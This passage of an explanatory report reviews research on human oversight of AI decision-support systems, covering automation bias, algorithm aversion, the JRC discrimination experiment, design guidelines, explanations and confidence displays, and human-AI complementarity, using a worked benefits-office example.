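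In a flight simulation that Mosier's group published in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The traditional checklist group provides a baseline for how many pilots would have erred anyway, which is missing from studies that only count how often people follow bad advice.

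Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the person never consults the contradicting evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, she knows of the evidence but follows the system anyway because she gives its output more authority. A caseworker who doesn't open the payslips shows the weak form. If she opens them, sees the duplicate and still assumes the system must be right, she shows the strong form. In signal detection terms, the weak form mainly lowers sensitivity, since she never sees the evidence, while the strong form sets the threshold too high. The office might address the weak form by requiring her to open the documents, but this wouldn't help a caseworker who has already read them.

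The strong form is harder to identify. Someone who sees slight contrary evidence but sides with a system that is right 95% of the time may be reasoning well, so the label should apply only when the evidence was strong enough to justify overriding the output.

Time pressure also makes the definition harder to apply. Some commentators have applied the term to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza, because analysts reportedly approved some targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to verify a target, the resulting deaths reflect wrongful use of the system by those who deployed it. Similarly, if a benefits office gave its caseworkers thirty seconds per file, blaming their psychology for mistakes would obscure management's decision to set that limit.

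### Mammograms and the role of expertise

In a well-known 2023 medical study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with recommendations from what was presented as an AI system. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong recommendations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy at every level of experience, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Specialist training therefore does not by itself protect a reviewer against a wrong output. The study doesn't show that the radiologists would have done better without such a system, because that also depends on how often its recommendations are wrong and how much the right ones help.

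Findings on expertise are mixed. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors judged advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label.

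Automation bias may not be specific to automation if doctors follow bad human advice as readily as bad computer advice. Barot suggests that the cause may be seeing any advice before forming their own view, in which case teaching doctors to distrust computers would not address it. The engine-fire experiment is evidence against extending this explanation to every case, since pilots complied far more often with the automated checklist than with the traditional one.

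*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps the user weigh hypotheses. The two designs can produce the same overall accuracy while changing how much evidence people require, and therefore which errors they make. This effect also appeared among domain experts. Accuracy alone would not reveal the difference, though an office might care a great deal whether its remaining errors affect eligible or ineligible claimants. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found in two online experiments that screen design can also change how well people detect errors when checking information extracted by AI.

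### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Some researchers instead use the term for a preference for human advice over the same advice from a machine. In the classic experiments, from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones. According to Barot, participants who had watched the algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer the human forecasts, even when these had up to twice the error rate.

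Reviewers can reject an output for reasons other than aversion. A caseworker who overrides a score because a claimant has just sent her a new tenancy agreement has information the system lacked. Calling her averse would require evidence that she rejects outputs she has no good reason to doubt.

The same people can appear to show both automation bias and aversion. In another 2021 experiment that Barot reviews, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without recommendations from a machine-learning model. Both groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the model alone, so the clinicians with recommendations must have ignored some good ones. But when the model was wrong, the clinicians who saw its recommendations did worse than those who had none.

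Low sensitivity alone can produce this pattern. The caseworker with a d′ of 1 overturns 31% of correct flags, which looks like aversion, and leaves 31% of wrong flags standing, which looks like automation bias. She may have no general attitude to computers. Telling her to trust the system more would lead her to overturn fewer correct flags but leave more wrong ones standing, and telling her to trust it less would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better evidence about individual cases.

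### Vigilance when errors are rare

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for something that rarely appears. With the better system, a caseworker who reviews 40 flags a day can expect to see two wrong ones. If the system improved to one wrong flag in 400, she might go two weeks before seeing another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also treats monitoring as signal detection, and notes that lapses of attention, weak motivation and poor training can keep a person from noticing the relevant cues.

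A reviewer whose attention has lapsed no longer takes in the evidence, whereas in the strong form of automation bias she weighs it and then defers to the system. Most of the evidence on vigilance comes from people who watch displays, such as the plant operators in Bainbridge's essay. A caseworker who must open every file has more to do, so it is uncertain how quickly her attention fades.

An inattentive reviewer can also look good in the statistics. If the caseworker stops reading the files and approves all 500 flags from the better system, 25 errors remain, compared with 155 when she reads them and applies her usual threshold. Her manager might conclude that she has improved. But if a faulty update doubles everyone's recorded income, and the system goes back to producing 1,000 flags with 600 wrong, approving everything leaves all 600 errors in place. Her usual review would have reduced them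 to 310. An office that keeps a reviewer for such emergencies needs to test whether she would notice one, because results from ordinary weeks don't measure that.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a system's advice when it agrees with one's own beliefs or prejudices and discounting it otherwise. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) connects the idea to work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, in which decision-makers give more weight to outputs that confirm their biases and contest those that contradict their preconceptions. It also cites Selten and colleagues, who found that police officers followed AI advice more often when it matched their professional intuition.

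The police finding can be read more generously. If an officer's intuition is informative, the officer has good reason to trust the system more when its output matches that intuition and less when it doesn't. This behaviour becomes discriminatory when the intuition rests on a belief about something that should not count, such as a person's ethnicity.

An office that looks only at totals could easily overlook selective adherence. Suppose half of the 600 wrong flags concern younger claimants and half older ones, and the caseworker clears 240 in the younger group but only 174 in the older group. Her overall hit rate is still 69%, but 126 eligible older claimants remain unpaid, compared with 60 younger ones. To find this disparity, the office would have to calculate her hit and false-alarm rates separately for each group.

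### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how human and machine bias combine. Gaudeul and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. They also said how much they would repay a lender who gave them 100 points that then grew to 300, as a proxy for creditworthiness. They were free to repay nothing.

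The researchers trained models on these results. A "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some got no AI advice, some got advice from the fair AI, and others got it from the generic AI. Those who got advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

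| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Bankers: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: points if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: sums solved by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| HR staff: sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The AI's advice did not help, mainly because they made little use of it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

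#### Gender and nationality

Without AI, participants tended to favour women. A woman paired with an otherwise similar man had about a 54% chance of being selected, even though 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared.

The project's two publications describe the generic AI's effect on gender bias slightly differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI turned the bias against men into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds this reversal among male participants, and says that overall the AI reduced the bias against men. In both accounts, the advice shifted choices towards men.

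The generic AI led participants to discriminate against Italians. The shift was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without AI. German participants were already biased against Italians without AI, and the fair AI did not remove this bias. Its model left out nationality, but participants could still take it into account.

The researchers also tested whether accurate and fair advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. The experiment did not support this, since participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. In theory, the advice could have this effect on an employer who hires a man unless a woman is at least 2 points better. If the woman would score 7 at the job and the man 6, an employer with perfect advice sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without the advice, the employer might misjudge the scores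 as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The money they gave up fits that conclusion, but "aversion" may be too strong, since people who choose the recommended applicant 55% of the time are closer to ignoring advice than to rejecting it. This distinction also affects how to interpret the finding that oversight failed to prevent discrimination. By ignoring most of the generic AI's recommendations, participants probably reduced the effect of its prejudice considerably, but they also lost the benefit of its accuracy. Nothing suggests that they recognised the discriminatory recommendations and overrode those in particular.

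#### What the professionals said

Thirteen participants volunteered for interviews, in which they repeated part of the task while thinking aloud. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. Judged by the four conditions for effective oversight, these participants had the power to override the AI and knew what it was doing, but they did not clearly intend to prevent discrimination.

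Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and doubted that AI could judge "soft" qualities such as how someone performs in an interview. Several believed that they considered how an applicant's characteristics fit together while the AI merely added them up. The researchers think their display encouraged this mistake, because the explanations graded each characteristic separately even though the models could combine them in complex ways.

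The Commission's researchers recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases (EU Policy Lab's project summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). The experiment supports monitoring the outcomes, since testing the fair AI alone would have missed the German participants' bias.

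#### Limits of the task

The experiment simplified real hiring and lending decisions. The job was five minutes of addition, and borrowers could keep the money without consequences. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more, and the "interview score" came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Discussions in the workshops that followed suggested that some of these facts were less relevant to one profession than to the other, such as income for hiring and education for lending. The stakes were also small, with human resources staff earning about €6 on average and bankers about €4.40.

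The setting probably made the professionals look worse than they are at work, where they can read documents and talk to applicants. It may tell us more about their prejudices, which don't depend on having that information. Participants also complained that they had no feedback on how their choices turned out, so they could not learn that the AI was choosing better applicants. A bank eventually learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

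## Design principles of human-centred machine learning and their tests

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could ignore the AI's grades but could not correct them. Human-centred machine learning grew partly out of systems that let users make corrections. Fails and Olsen described an early one, Crayons, in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Crayons learned to pick out an object in a picture, such as a hand. The user brushed over a few pixels to mark them as hand or background, the program classified the rest and displayed the result, and the user added strokes where it was wrong. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) report in *Power to the People* that most users concentrated on the parts Crayons had misclassified, so each round gave it new examples where it was failing.

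People who know the subject have much less influence in ordinary machine learning than in interactive machine learning. *Power to the People* describes machine learning specialists who sorted proteins into groups, met biochemists to hear which groups looked wrong, adjusted the software and arranged another meeting. In interactive machine learning, the model changes slightly and immediately after each correction, so the person can see what the correction did and try something else if it made things worse.

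The article also warned designers against treating users as "oracles" who will label whatever the software puts in front of them. People who taught a robot by answering its constant questions found them annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. In other experiments, people who trained software with rewards and penalties gave more rewards than penalties. A simulated frog meant to reach water could then learn to avoid it, presumably because reaching it ended the rewards. A caseworker's decisions are also imperfect training data. If she leaves a wrong flag standing because she is tired, software that treats that as agreement will learn the mistake.

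### Eighteen guidelines

By the late 2010s, advice on designing AI products was scattered across research papers, articles and company handbooks. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues collected 168 recommendations, grouped related ones, and discarded those that were too vague, too narrow or not specific to AI. Eleven members of the team tried the remaining 20 on 13 products, then merged, split and dropped some, leaving 18.

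| When it applies | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| At first use | Make clear what the system can do; make clear how well it does it |
| During use | Time services to the context; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up, to dismiss and to correct; do less when in doubt; make clear why it did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from behaviour; adapt cautiously; encourage detailed feedback; show the consequences of user actions; provide global controls; announce changes |

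For the main test, 49 people with experience of usability work, including designers and researchers, each examined one feature of a popular product, such as route planning or email filtering, and looked for examples of every guideline. Across 20 products they found 313 applications, 277 violations and 89 neutral cases, and in 106 cases they judged a guideline did not apply. They found examples of nearly every guideline in every product category. The guideline on explanations was among the most frequently violated, because evaluators often could not find out why a shop or music service had recommended something. Evaluators disagreed about social bias. One thought a navigation app could not be biased because it only looks for the fastest route, while another noticed that the app assumed everyone walks at a healthy person's speed.

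The exercise established that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but not that people decide better when a product follows them. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, came a little closer by asking ordinary users. They ran a separate survey for each guideline, in which participants read about two versions of a fictional office product, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it. For example, one presentation coach listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, and the other only promised to improve the user's style. The analysis covered 1,043 people. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which draws on the same surveys, reports that participants generally thought the products that followed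 the guidelines more useful. Those who preferred the other version often mentioned privacy or trust.

Two of the 18 surveys failed because the difference between the products was not noticeable enough. Those two surveys concerned guidelines that matter a great deal for oversight: making clear how well the system performs, and showing users the consequences of their actions. In all 18 surveys, participants rated products they had only read about, and nobody had to catch an error.

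### What later reviews added

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, merged the advice of Apple, Google and Microsoft into one structure and compared what each company emphasised. Later papers examine why such advice is hard to follow. According to *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), designers need to understand what the AI can do to follow the guidelines, which don't explain how to find out. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) adds that many human-centred activities begin only after engineers have made the critical technical decisions. By then, a benefits office can still improve the wording on a screen, but it will be reluctant to replace a model trained on bad fraud referrals.

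A more serious problem for oversight is that the guidelines mostly address consumer products and neglect workplace processes, as *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026) points out. A bad song recommendation affects the person using the music service, but in the benefits office the caseworker uses the screen and a wrong decision affects the claimant, who never sees it. A screen that is clear and convenient for the caseworker could satisfy most of the 18 guidelines even if she wrongly withholds hundreds of payments while using it.

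*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers published since 2019 and derives 14 principles for AI agents, which can pursue a goal over many steps. It keeps the four phases of the 2019 list but adds issues that rarely arise with shopping recommendations, such as negotiating who is in control, preventing unhealthy dependence, and sharing the work of recovering from mistakes.

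One principle of human-centred machine learning puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. Suppose one version of an office's software misreads 60 payslips, all from people paid weekly, and another misreads 40 at random. A caseworker who knows this can check every weekly payslip and correct all 60 errors. If she catches 69% of the random errors, about 12 remain. The less accurate version therefore gives better results after review, although if nobody checks, all its errors fall on people paid weekly. Once the office has found such a pattern, it would do better to repair the software than to keep checking for the errors.

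### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so that a design can have a lot of both. One of his examples is the camera, which does much of the technical work while people still think of themselves as operating it. He thinks it is a mistake to use a single scale, on which a designer can add automation only by taking control away from the person. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank published such a scale in 1978. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

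He allows for exceptions, such as airbags, which have to open before anyone could approve it, and piano playing, which people want to do themselves. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automated flight-control system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and pilots got no training in switching to manual override. Over-control lets a train driver take a curve at a deadly speed that an automatic limit would have prevented.

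Shneiderman supports his claim with examples and does not measure either dimension. The examples are also easier than case review, because a photographer sees at once whether a picture is blurred, while a caseworker may never learn whether a claim she refused was sound. Still, his claim seems right if "control" means control over something specific. The office's software could automate much of the work by collecting payslips, adding them up and checking all 10,000 claims for duplicates, while the caseworker could still change any entry, see the total recalculated and release the payment. She would have much less control if she could only veto a score she cannot examine, even though she would sign every decision.

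### Six principles on a review screen

In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 330 principles in 35 papers on explanation alone. Six principles cover most of what matters for a benefits office's review screen: starting from a need, showing what the system can do and how well, making correction easy, supporting judgement, learning cautiously from users, and measuring results for the people affected.

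An office starting from a need would find out what its caseworkers have trouble doing before it designs anything. The 18 guidelines do not cover this step because they presuppose an AI feature. If most wrong flags come from duplicated payslips, a simple duplicate check may help caseworkers more than a risk score.

The screen should then show which facts go into the score, what the software cannot read, and how often its flags are wrong. In the original office, this means telling the caseworker that six out of ten flagged claims are eligible. Managers may find the figure embarrassing, but without it she cannot know how much contrary evidence should change her mind.

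A reviewer can easily correct an error if she can delete a duplicate payslip, see the income and score change, and release the payment on the same page. Requiring her to fill in a form to reject a flag that she could accept with one click makes correction hard.

Supporting judgement mostly means showing the reviewer evidence. For example, she can reach her own conclusion from two payslips shown side by side with their dates and reference numbers, whereas a red "high risk" banner gives her a conclusion to agree with.

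Learning from her decisions takes more care. When she deletes a duplicate, she corrects a fact, and the software can use the correction immediately for that claim. When she releases a payment because she believes a claimant's explanation, she makes a judgement that another caseworker might not share. The screen should record whether she corrected a fact or made a judgement, and the office should test any change to the model on old cases before it affects new ones.

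Finally, the office should count the eligible claimants it wrongly kept waiting, and record how long they waited and which groups they belong to. Claimants can help decide which delays and errors matter most. Minutes per file and staff satisfaction are easier to collect, but both could improve if caseworkers stopped reading the files, so neither is a reliable measure of better decisions.

### Explanations

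Telling a caseworker why the system flagged a claim may not help them recognise a bad reason. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of explanations on roughly 1,600 people, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of threshold with no gain in sensitivity.

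In the 2021 experiment on psychiatric treatment choices, described in *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues also tested explanations. They gave 220 clinicians a series of cases, some without advice and others with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation, and compared the clinicians' choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy when they came with an explanation that was easy to understand but contained little information. An office might well choose this kind of explanation for busy staff.

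*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people ignore explanations when checking them is as much work as doing the task. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it. On this account, people may accept wrong advice to save effort, and a designer can change how much effort checking takes.

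These experiments predate the widespread use of large language models at work, but a newer one suggests that the problem remains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations again made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

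The mazes and the sources both gave people something to check. A caseworker who reads that declared income added 0.31 to a claimant's score learns something about the model but cannot tell whether the income is correct. A link from the income figure to the payslips behind it would let her find the duplicate in seconds. Designers may neglect this because, as *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) observes, how to present explanations is often a secondary concern in system design.

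### A first judgement before the advice

A designer can delay the AI's advice instead of explaining it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these three forms of delay reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it.

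The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an office that let its staff vote on a new screen might reject the one that worked best. The same problem is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one on the 18 guidelines, which measured how useful and trustworthy a product seemed.

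Hiding the score changes little in a benefits office if the queue contains only flagged claims, because the caseworker knows that each claim was flagged before she opens the file. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims. It could use the same random sample of 900 that it could use to estimate its misses, which would make flagged and unflagged files almost equally common but nearly double her work.

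### Confidence displays

A system can show its confidence in each output so that people know when to look harder. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where participants guessed from census-type data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. As intended, people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate. Knowing that confidence is low helps only someone who has a better way to find the answer, and the participants had little knowledge that the AI lacked. A caseworker could benefit more from the display, because they can telephone the claimant for information the AI doesn't have.

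The wording of a language model's answer can act as a confidence display even if nobody intended it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers any better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

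The score on the screen also has to mean what people think it means. In the original benefits office, every flagged claim scores at least 0.7, but only 40% of them are ineligible. A caseworker who reads 0.72 as a 72% chance that the claim is ineligible will be far too suspicious. It would be more accurate to display "About four in ten flagged claims turn out to be ineligible", and the office could calculate separate figures for higher and lower scores once it had investigated enough claims. Even an accurate figure for a group of claims can mislead about one of them. If the software has counted a payslip twice, for example, it may produce a very confident score from the wrong income.

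### Planted cases

Airport security has dealt with rare errors for decades. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Many airport X-ray machines occasionally insert an artificial gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, and afterwards show the screener that it was a test. This makes threats seem less rare, gives the screener practice, and lets managers measure how many of the artificial threats she catches.

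If the office with the better system added four deliberately wrong flags a day to a caseworker's usual 40, she would see about six wrong flags among 44 instead of two among 40. After 25 working days, the office would have results for 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a hit rate of 69% to within about nine percentage points. At ten minutes a file, checking them would take nearly 17 hours of her time. The office would also have to remove the planted files before any payment or refusal went out, and it should tell staff that it uses them.

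The planted files also raise the share of wrong flags in the caseworker's queue from 5% to 14%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold for the real flags is still a β of 19, but right flags now outnumber wrong ones in her queue by only about six to one. If she adapts to that ratio, she will overturn real flags too readily. Telling her the true error rate might help. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since a caseworker who has learned to spot obvious duplicates may still miss a misread tenancy agreement. The size of the effect in the airport research may not carry over, because looking for a knife in a picture is quite different from reading a benefit claim.

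### Workshops on oversight as a job

Most of these experiments took each participant less than an hour, but reviewers may do the work every day for years. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what would make oversight a good job as well as an effective check. They put 12 people who had graded work in psychology or computer science into four groups of three. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

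Most participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this pointless because it saved no time, and reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards they thought of better ways to spend the 20 minutes, such as checking answers with zero or full marks, where they expected more mistakes, or students who had narrowly failed. One participant who had concentrated on full marks disliked that every error they found made a student worse off. Another, who looked for students the AI might have failed unjustly, had a better time.

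In a second session, the groups made paper models of the screen they wanted. Several design choices were meant to keep participants from slipping back into grading. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also wanted company, so one group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or strange answers with colleagues, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Some wanted to discuss grades with the AI as if it were a colleague, which is close to the idea of computers as teammates that Shneiderman rejects. The researchers note that a humanlike AI could meet a real need for contact but also increase bias and overreliance.

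They derived twelve considerations from the workshops and from research on job design, grouped under five headings: work should be stimulating, allow mastery, give autonomy, connect people with others, and be tolerable. The list is a plausible guide to what overseers want, but nobody tested whether the paper screens helped anyone find more errors. Some of the ideas also have legal consequences. If a benefits office removed the accept button and let caseworkers choose which claims to open, decisions on the unopened claims would presumably count as solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

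### Three months with eight tutors

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who had to oversee an AI assistant for a whole teaching period. The assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave out four questionnaires.

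By the first workshop, the tutors found the task repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. In week nine the researchers changed six things:

- Tutors could filter conversations and choose which to review.
- They could save a conversation for later.
- They received comments on their own feedback.
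- They could share conversations with other tutors.
- They could send messages to students.
- The assistant got new instructions based on the tutors' comments, mainly to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. They praised the sharing page for creating a community, yet all but one rated the task's connection to others as unchanged or weaker. The researchers suspect that the page made tutors notice that this connection had been missing. The study had eight participants, no comparison group and about three weeks of use, so it cannot settle such questions. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found.

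Its most useful finding is that none of the six changes could resolve the tutors' disagreement about how the assistant should behave. One tutor even realised they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. The researchers conclude that a screen can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to decide what the standard is. Similarly, if nobody has told caseworkers whether a claimant who reports new income two weeks late has failed to declare it, two careful caseworkers could read the same payslips and reach opposite decisions, however good the screen is.

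The researchers also caution designers against encouraging tutors to learn from the assistant's answers. Several tutors enjoyed this, and it could make the job more interesting, but tutors who learn from the assistant what a good answer looks like may become less able to notice when it gives a bad one.

### When the screen is not the problem

An obvious objection to this design work is that reviewers mostly fail because they lack time or authority, which no screen can supply. Suppose a proper review, including a telephone call, takes 20 minutes. The original office's 1,000 flagged claims then need 333 hours. If they arrive every month and the office's only caseworker has 150 hours to spend on them, she has nine minutes for each. A screen that saved three minutes per file would free 50 hours, but she would still need 283. The office has to hire someone, flag fewer claims or accept that many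 reviews will be superficial. The 2025 workshops led to the similar conclusion that an interface can present work in a manageable way, but supervisors must avoid assigning more than reviewers can handle.

A caseworker's authority depends partly on software design, since she cannot release a payment if the software has no button for it. But the button will not help if she expects trouble from her manager whenever she presses it, as the Polish employment counsellors did when they considered changing a profile. A polished interface may even make matters worse by persuading auditors that someone is really checking the decisions.

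Design still matters, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. In the experiments, clinicians and maze-solvers working under the same conditions decided differently depending on what the screen showed. An office can find out which problem it has by giving caseworkers files with known errors under different conditions. If they catch the errors only when they have unlimited time, the office needs more staff or fewer flags. If extra time doesn't help but placing the payslips side by side does, it needs a better screen. If they can point out the errors in private but leave them uncorrected in the live system, the office should look at how managers treat people who override the system.

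## When a person and a system together beat either alone

A caseworker with enough time, a good screen and a supportive manager can still leave more errors than the system would have made alone, as in the signal-detection example. Whether the combination has worked depends on what it is compared with. Complementarity means that the person and the system together do better than either does alone. Augmentation means only that the person does better with the system than without it.

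*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people and an AI together beat either alone on one task but not on another. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice helped people, but the AI alone did better. When they identified birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. This second result is complementarity, which the paper calls "synergy".

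*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve by always following an accurate system's advice, so augmentation is easy to achieve with such a system. An office that reports fewer mistakes since its staff got the software has therefore given little evidence that the staff and software together do better than the software alone. Augmentation is still the right test where the law requires a person to decide, because the system cannot be used alone there.

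### Different information and different abilities

A person and a system can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace these differences to two sources. The first is information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while software may have only the scan. The second is ability. Given the same information, software can detect tiny variations across large amounts of data, while people can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a lifetime of other experience.

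Researchers ran two experiments to test how differences in information and in strengths affect what people and models gain by working together. In the first, people estimated house prices with advice from a model that had only a table of facts about each house, while a photograph gave them information the model lacked. In the second, people classified images with one of two models, one of which had strengths more unlike theirs than the other did. Both differences increased the possible gain from working together and the gain people actually achieved.

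A person and a system can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. When the AI was set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, it flagged 1,292 cancers and they flagged 1,291. But the AI's total included 126 cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed later, while the radiologists' total included 39. The AI flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening, but that comparison favours the radiologists, whose own readings had helped to find those cancers.

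A person and a system can also reach an answer together that neither first proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes. Suppose the software calculates a benefit of £400 and the caseworker calculates £300. When she looks for the reason they differ, she may find that each overlooked something and that the right figure is £350. But most of the possible gain in case review probably comes from simply letting whichever of them is more likely to be right decide the case.

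### Dividing 1,000 claims

Suppose an office has 1,000 claims, of which 800 are routine and 200 unusual, perhaps because the claimant is self-employed or has just separated from a partner. The system is better at routine claims and the caseworker at unusual ones.

| | Right on 800 routine claims | Right on 200 unusual claims | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 784 (98%) | 120 (60%) | 90.4% |
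| Caseworker alone | 720 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 88.0% |
| Perfect routing by type | 784 | 160 | 94.4% |
| Imperfect router | 778 | 152 | 93.0% |

Perfect routing sends every routine claim to the system and every unusual one to the caseworker. A real router will misroute some claims. The router in the last row sends the caseworker 80% of the unusual claims and 10% of the routine ones, 240 in all, and the combination still does better than either the system or the caseworker alone.

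Each unusual claim sent to her adds 0.2 correct decisions on average, and each routine one subtracts 0.08. If the router sends her a share *u* of the unusual claims and a share *v* of the routine ones, the gain over the system alone is

40*u* − 64*v* correct decisions.

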